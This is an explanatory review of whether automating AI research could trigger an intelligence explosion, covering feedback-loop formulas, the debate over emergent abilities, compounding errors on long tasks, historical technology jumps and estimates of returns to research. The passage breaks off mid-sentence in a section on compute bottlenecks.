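Many forecasts start from the full automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that the main analysis in the literature covers what happens after that point, when people no longer limit how fast AI labour can grow. The review estimates that if AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million of them. Such a developer now employs thousands of human researchers.

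But a convenient starting point for a model need not be the point at which the feedback starts. Suppose AI does its share of the research 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last tenth of the work. An observer should expect this steep rise if full automation is what matters. But research already goes 50 times as fast when people still do one task in a hundred, and automating the rest only doubles that speed. Each time AI halves the share of work left to people, the maximum possible speed doubles, so research can keep accelerating as long as the halving continues.

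*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post about the wider economy, similarly argues that partial automation can cause a temporary period of explosive growth, even though the slowest task determines growth in the long run. The review also finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if the other tasks are automated fast enough. It calls the evidence indirect, because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

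Even a singularity may not require full automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes an example of one without it. Davidson and Houlden's equations show how this is possible. Their central growth exponent is above 1 even though the company's stock of computers never grows, and it would be the same if a fixed team of people with the same weight in the research replaced those computers.

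This result depends on more AI labour always being able to make up for some of the missing human labour. If people instead do tasks that only they can do, the table applies and their share of the work sets a ceiling. The two cases can look similar until the human share becomes the main obstacle.

### A threshold without a new ability

The remaining possibility is that the loop needs no particular ability at all. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, gives a formula for loop strength:

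R = aχ/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase the productivity of AI research if nothing limited the effect. The term χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next AI system after testing, review, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds.

To work out examples, Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of current research methods. He assumes that the surviving share rises smoothly as AI improves, and that progress gets harder without limit as x approaches 1:

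χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) and σ = β/(1 − x)

Here k controls how sharply the surviving share rises, and β how quickly progress gets harder. Loop strength is then

R = aχ(1 − x)/β

With a = 3, β = 2 and k = 10, the result is:

| Capability (x) | Surviving share (χ) | Distance left (1 − x) | Loop strength (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 1.06 |
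| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

At first, the surviving share rises faster than the distance left shrinks, so R climbs, passing 1 at about x = 0.11. By x = 0.3 nearly all of each gain survives, so that share can hardly rise, and growing difficulty brings R back below 1. The loop crosses the threshold twice, even though capability rises smoothly and no new ability appears.

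An observer would be very unlikely to notice feedback crossing 1. If we ignore the delay before an improvement feeds back into research, progress in this example slows by about 2 percent before the first crossing, speeds up by about 2 percent between the two crossings, and then starts to slow again. The feedback still matters a great deal, because without it progress at x = 0.3 would be only half as fast as at the start. Feedback slightly below 1 helps progress nearly as much as feedback slightly above 1.

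The loop can also cross the threshold without any change in the AI's abilities. At x = 0, half of each gain is lost before it reaches the next system. If a company improved its testing and review so that 80 percent of each gain carried over, R would rise from 0.75 to 1.2 with the same AI. Slower security checks could lower R again.

The same formula can include a minimum skill level. If an AI's research is too unreliable to use, hardly any of the gain remains, and a new skill might change that quickly. Raising k from 10 to 100 represents such a change and, at x = 0.05, increases R from 0.89 to 1.42. So the formula allows for a sudden start, but the suddenness comes from the value chosen for k, which no one has measured.

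Burtsev ran the model with different values of a, keeping β at 2 and k at 10. He marked AGI, meaning broad competence across important tasks, at x = 0.5, and ASI, meaning much greater ability at the same tasks, at x = 0.8. The column for the highest loop strength follows from his formula.

| Recursive gain (a) | Highest loop strength | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
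| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far below the threshold brings ASI forward by 22 years. It brings AGI forward by much less, because the gains have had less time to add up. At the other extreme, AGI and ASI arrive less than six months apart. In the two fastest cases, R is already above 1 at the start, so no new ability has to emerge for the loop to become self-amplifying.

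These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the no-feedback pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly matching expert surveys, and assumed where AGI and ASI fall on the scale. He says no direct estimates exist for a, β or k. The model also keeps the limit of current methods fixed. A scientific breakthrough would move that limit, which could push R above 1 again and start another period of amplification.

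How soon amplification becomes noticeable depends on generation time, which Burtsev sets at half a year. However productive research becomes, a small extra gain cannot grow faster than ln(R) divided by the generation time. With R at 1.06, that limit is about 12 percent a year, so the gain would take about six years to double. With R at 5.29, it could double in two and a half months.

Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R is above 1. A company can speed up progress by buying more computers without raising R, and a loop whose R has just passed 1 may produce progress at an ordinary pace for years. It would be more useful to measure the loop itself, such as how much each new AI system adds to research productivity and how much of that gain reaches its successor.

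*From Grind to Grasp* proposes a test for this. A new version of an AI should be able to make a further improvement of similar size with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same work. The test also requires evidence that the predecessor helped to produce the new version. Qwen's two gains of 3 points in the experiment by Qu and colleagues are the right kind of evidence, but because the gains are equal, they could pass only if the second took less work than the first.

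## Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually

In Burtsev's model, feedback can become self-amplifying even though AI improves smoothly. But if one AI model lacks a skill that matters to AI research and the next has it, the feedback could strengthen with little warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities this suddenly.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The score then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute, so the threshold depended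 on the model as well as the task.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives the best-known figures. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Another of the examples shows that flat scores at smaller scales do not rule out improvement at larger ones. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. PaLM, with much the same design and about eight times the training compute, later beat chance.

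Wei and colleagues also listed a model's ability to judge its own answers, which matters for self-improvement. Asking a model whether its answer was true became the better way to predict its accuracy only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Two years later, Song and colleagues got some benefit from a similar method with a model about a hundredth of that size. So a threshold that seems to depend on size can fall quickly as training improves.

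### The "mirage" reply

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for a nearly right answer.

If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting all L digits of an answer right is about p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises that chance from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many digits the GPT-3 models got wrong, instead of scoring whole answers, the models improved smoothly with size.

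They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 percent of the time. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by changing how the models were scored.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this on six of their tasks. As small models increased in size, they steadily gave more probability to the right answer, even though their scores stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

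The reply shows that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the model, but the jump in the score can still matter. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Small errors can matter as much in much of AI research, where one serious bug may make a training program worthless. Partial credit helps people forecast an ability, but an all-or-nothing score is often a better measure of its practical value.

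### Long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that must get every step of a task right. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, it completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 99 percent raises the completion rate to 82 percent.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.1% |
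| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If an agent makes errors on 20 percent of steps and that rate halves every year, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and then 78 percent over four years. The agent goes from nearly useless to usually successful in three years, although its error rate falls at the same pace throughout.

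This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. An agent can also fix its mistakes. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten, the share of steps that end up correct rises from 90 to 99 percent, and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12 to 82 percent. An agent that suddenly learned to notice its own errors could therefore improve abruptly at long tasks without getting better at the individual steps.

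Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how much the length of an ordinary work task affects whether language models succeed at it. They gave 41 models examples of 6,648 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings, and a response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60 percent of the time, and making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

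If a ten-hour task had ten times as many independent steps as a one-hour task, and errors compounded, a model that succeeded at 60 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent, of ten-hour tasks. The curve that Mertens and colleagues measured gives about 53 percent. They call this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding.

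Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10 percent of the time, so their tasks were easier for AI than a random sample of work. They also note that METR found success rates fell much more steeply with task length on software and research tasks. This may be because a small flaw can stop a program from running, whereas a reader can accept a report with small flaws. AI research is closer to METR's tasks, so compounding errors probably matter more in AI research than in office work.

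The flat curve also means that the same progress can look slow or fast depending on how people describe it. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to 70 percent, a gain of less than ten points a year. Because the curve is so flat, that is equivalent to keeping the same success rate on tasks about 40 times as long, with task length doubling every 2.7 months.

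### Jumps that survive a smoother score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps in ability that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain. The researchers followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. On two large sets of exam questions, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then they rose. The turning point remained when the researchers gave partial credit, based on the probability that a model assigned to the right answer.

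Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck plays a large part in whether a model gains an ability. Every training run starts from random numbers, set by a "seed", and companies rarely repeat a large run with a different seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. The chance of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size.

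The researchers repeated the test on language models by resetting the top layer of Qwen2.5 models and training them further, with 80 seeds for each mixture of data. When a tenth of the training data consisted of exam questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about 25 percent or higher. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. But the two groups differed mostly in whether they could answer in the right format, which is a far more basic skill than doing research.

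Under this account, the jump is real for each model, but its timing is partly due to chance. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of learning a skill in one generation, and the chance rises by 20 percentage points in each later generation. A company that trains one model per generation will see the skill arrive all at once, at a date it could not have predicted. If five companies each train a model in the first generation, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them gets the skill. The AI industry might therefore acquire an important skill well before a typical model has it.

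The models still needed some minimum size. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. The group of successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of emergent abilities. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

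The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it uses. Some heads learned to look at the previous word and others to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model from just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the model's attention patterns had been holding it back.

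*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, argues that researchers should require evidence of this kind. In physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. By that standard, the shape of a test curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, and a reorganisation might occur even when the curve is smooth. The Pythia experiment comes closer to meeting the standard, but only for very simple skills in models far smaller than those companies now use.

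Other evidence suggests that these small jumps mostly average out. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang reanalyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. On twelve widely used tests, performance changed with size but showed no sharp transition. This doesn't contradict the experiments with seeds. Each test contains many kinds of question, and the models differed in their data and training, so a general measure of AI ability can rise smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly.

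### Whether people can see a jump coming

A sudden ability is less dangerous if developers can predict it. Apple's Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict test scores directly from training compute. They used 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that a simple formula fits twelve common tests:

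−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, after adjusting for guessing, and C is training compute. A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each test. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that starts at 0.8 percent reaches 9, 30, 55 and then 74 percent over four such increases. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula of the same form to explain how smooth progress can look abrupt.

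Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to smaller models, and it predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about 2 points on average. However, they fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their result therefore shows that people can predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but it gives little evidence about when an ability will appear.

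Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Of the 46 tasks they reviewed from an earlier study, only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used different answer choices and differed in other details. The Apple team worked with one carefully controlled family of models, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of Lourie, Hu and Cho. A company with that control over its models can forecast better than an outsider who compares published results.

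Another approach is to forecast an ability by watching for its parts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. All of them eventually learned to continue repeated patterns. The time at which a model formed a previous-word head, one part of this ability, had a correlation of 0.977 with the time at which the ability appeared, and typically came earlier by about 15 percent of the training run.

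This signal also gave false alarms in an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful for other reasons. It did so in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the ability. A rule that also checked for the other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method works only when researchers already know how an ability is built, and nobody knows this for skill at AI research.

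### A late surge from smooth automation

Progress in AI research could surge even if no ability appeared suddenly. When the work left to people sets the pace, automating 50 percent of the research allows a speed-up of at most 2 times, 90 percent at most 10 times, and 99 percent at most 100 times.

The timing depends on how that share falls. If AI takes over another 10 percent of the original work each year, the limit reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, then climbs to 100 in less than eleven months. If the human share instead halves every year, the limit doubles every year, with no surge at the end. The last tasks may well be the hardest to automate, which would make the second pattern, or a slower one, more likely.

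These limits assume that AI does its part almost instantly, that nothing else holds up the work, and that people can move to whatever tasks remain. If a tenth of a company's researchers did the one kind of work that AI cannot do, and nobody else could learn it, automating everything else would not raise the company's output.

Even a small amount of other slow work makes the surge much weaker. The middle column below assumes that a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that cannot be sped up, and that AI automates a share of the rest. The last column assumes no waiting, but people spend 5 percent of each automated task's original time checking the AI's work.

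| Share automated | Only the remaining human work is slow | A fifth of the time is waiting for experiments | People check the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times | 17 times |

When the delay for experiments is included, going from 90 to 99 percent automation speeds up research by only a third. Companies could reduce the delay by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones, so it need not stay at a fifth. But anyone who expects a surge from the last few percent of automation has to explain why experiments and checking would not become the bottleneck.

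AI Impacts considers a related argument, that a machine good enough to replace a person at everything will already be far better than people at some things. It answers that machines usually start by helping people, so their strengths come into use early. Drivers, for example, used computers for navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But not every strength can be used early. A computer's fast reactions are of little use while a person is still steering, and an AI's ability to think much faster than people may also be of little use if it has to keep stopping for human decisions.

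### The leap from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees seems to support sudden gains, but Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for science or technology.

AI Impacts extends this reply by arguing that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is not clear humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If something had selected for human-like achievements, it would probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains the whole gap. Language lets people build on one another's discoveries, so groups may account for much of human success.

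The reply assumes that AI developers select for the relevant skills. Wei and colleagues point out that the tasks on which they saw jumps were not an explicit part of the models' initial training, which only taught them to predict text. The skills were by-products of that training, as the ability to do science was a by-product of evolution. Companies now also train models directly on programming and other useful work, and would notice a model that was moderately good at AI research. A jump like the one in human evolution is more plausible for a skill that nobody is training or testing for.

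The comparison also gives little evidence about speed. It suggests that a small change in a brain can eventually have enormous consequences, but those consequences could have built up slowly as people accumulated knowledge.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technology trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

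| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Number of jumps | Events that caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 88 | 63 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39 | 29 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 12 | 14 | 10 |

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Even so, a trend had only about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in a given year. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

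Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

But ten years is a very demanding standard for AI. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would be a ten-billion-fold gain. A three-year jump would not count, although three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. The study is therefore good evidence against very large jumps, but it can't rule out jumps big enough to matter for AI research.

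The causes of the jumps are more informative than their number. Before 1919, aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one could, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes had passed a threshold in range, even though their own speed had improved gradually. Grace thinks people who followed rocket progress could have foreseen the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles. AI research could speed up suddenly in the same way if AI became reliable enough to work alone only after it was already much faster than people.

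Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They depended on newly discovered physics, an enormous project and a chain reaction that required a critical mass. Yet it is not clear that they made explosions cheaper. AI Impacts suggests that, in general, if people can see that passing a threshold would be very valuable, they will spend heavily to reach it, and the cost will offset much of the gain.

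Many jumps came with a lasting change in the pace of progress. In 1987, a new material raised the highest temperature for superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern holds for AI, the faster progress after a jump could matter more than the jump.

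### What a sudden ability would change

A new ability speeds up AI research only as far as its absence was holding the research back. If it raises AI's share of the work from 50 to 55 percent, the limit in the simplest case above rises from 2 to 2.2. If it raises that share from 90 to 95 percent, the limit doubles from 10 to 20. The same advance would therefore attract little notice early on but could greatly speed up research later.

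A sudden doubling of research speed would not necessarily start a runaway, because the gain fades if the growth exponent is below 1. A new ability would start one only if it raised loop strength above 1 and kept it there as the remaining problems got harder. It could raise loop strength by, for example, removing a bottleneck that had kept better AI from producing faster research.

Gradual abilities do not guarantee a gradual takeoff either. Christiano may be right that a slightly worse AI will come before each better one, but the effects could still arrive suddenly if errors compound across steps or the last few human tasks hold back the overall speed of research. In that case, a falling error rate per step and a shrinking share of work left to people would be warning signs, even while the overall speed had barely changed.

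## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

AI research can keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of further improvements slows it down. Economists have turned this into a condition that can be checked, at least roughly, against data on past research.

### The condition for acceleration

Jones's research equation, in the form that later authors use for AI, is

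dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the general pace. As before, λ is how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the bottom of the fraction rises and the top does not, so growth slows.

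Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same computers can run twice as many. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A rises with A only if λ/β is greater than 1. If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

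The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, and people can estimate it before AI takes over any research. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. The returns therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, the returns are 2.

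Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time.

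Software can improve quickly even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If the returns are 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought collects estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI:

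| Field | Returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the returns for language models were at least as high. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is much rougher, because it uses the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees to measure research effort, and few of those programmers and graduates were inventing algorithms. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, and dividing that by the growth in jobs and degrees, about 7 percent a year, gives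 4.

Computer chips are a useful comparison because Thorstad cites them as evidence of falling research productivity. Forethought reports that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be too high, but they show that research can get much harder while its returns, measured in halvings per doubling, stay well above 1.

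Forethought then makes much the same adjustments as Davidson and Houlden. New abilities and improvements after the main training might each double the returns, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, which puts the threshold of 1 in the middle of the range.

The evidence behind these adjustments is thin, and the original estimates have problems too. Counting the researchers in a field doesn't measure how good they are, and it leaves out ideas from outside the field. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that came from image recognition. If the outside research grew more slowly than the field, the true returns are higher than the estimate. The image-recognition data also measure how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently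 each one runs.

The most serious problem is that computers were getting faster throughout the period. If part of the progress came from bigger experiments, the estimates overstate what researchers contributed. Researchers may also have found many easy improvements because each new generation of computers let them try things at a new scale. They would lose that source if the stock of computers stayed fixed.

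### Before AI does all the research

AI does only part of the research today, so λ/β alone does not determine whether the present feedback sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for the present as a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The condition is

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

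Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.

The product is a rearrangement of loop strength, so it exceeds 1 exactly when loop strength does, though the two values can differ. In the invented example near the start, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raised research speed by 0.5 percent directly and 0.4 percent through more capable AI, for a loop strength of 0.9. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition leaves 0.4 against a requirement of 0.5, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives a product of 0.8.

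Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives returns of 1. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from the historical link between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each tripling of training compute has been associated with a rise of about 7.1 points, and they assume that tripling efficiency raises scores by the same amount.

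The 15 percent threshold follows from these two figures. If tripling efficiency requires tripling research effort, the resulting gain of 7.1 points must triple research effort again for the process to continue unaided. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, and 1.1 divided by 7.1 is about 0.15 per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

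The observed figure of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, and on the assumption that AI gave them no help in February 2025, when that period began. Studies at the time had not clearly shown any benefit, and an influential one found that AI slowed programmers down. At 9 percent, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6.

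Even if the engineers were right, 9 percent is probably too high, because labour is only one part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling it raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is about 3 percent per point, which matches the more optimistic end of Naam's estimate.

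Spending gives another way to estimate the same quantity. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one extra point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point adds about 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. For each point to add 15 percent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget this way. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

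The threshold is as uncertain as the observed figure. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5 to 3 times for the main stage of training alone, and from 3.5 to 10 times for all methods combined. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year since companies began using many coding agents. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to other values, and the fivefold growth in effort is hypothetical.

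| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Needed from each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the engineers' 9 percent would already be enough for the feedback to sustain itself, though 3 percent would not. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out that the newest models have reached the threshold.

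Cunningham and colleagues also consider a separate loop, in which AI research finds more efficient ways to run trained models, letting the same chips do more research. This could carry the total feedback over the threshold even if better training could not. They think this loop is weak at present because METR found that agents working on one training program soon stopped finding improvements, however much was spent on running them.

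### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Passing the threshold does not guarantee that the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of its own development than with others, and they think this will probably produce "growth spurts".

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power. In every round of research, AI can halve the computing power that the first process needs, but it cannot improve the second. The total falls from 100 units to 75, 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1, so overall efficiency rises by 33 percent in the first round and then by 20, 11 and 6 percent. It can never more than double, even though AI keeps improving the first process at the same rate.

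A spurt can also end because a method nears its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use half of a chip's capacity, perfect programs could at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results people can check using few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect less help with the basic design of models, where testing an idea takes far more resources.

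Progress may also be limited to certain skills. The feedback only requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, not at running a business or treating patients. If better algorithms keep improving AI's research skills but help its other skills less and less, research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy. This might happen if AI learns research skills from automatic tests while other skills depend on scarce data about the world. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to reach other work with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and software, while messier fields lag behind.

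The narrow case could turn into the broad one. An AI that was looking only for higher test scores might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help almost everywhere. But such a discovery may require the kind of research that narrow systems are bad at.

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The condition λ/β > 1, as described so far, leaves out the computing power that AI companies need to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional computers, most of the researchers might have to wait for results.

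Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how much this matters. They describe research effort with a standard economic formula. If labour and computing power have equal weights, it is

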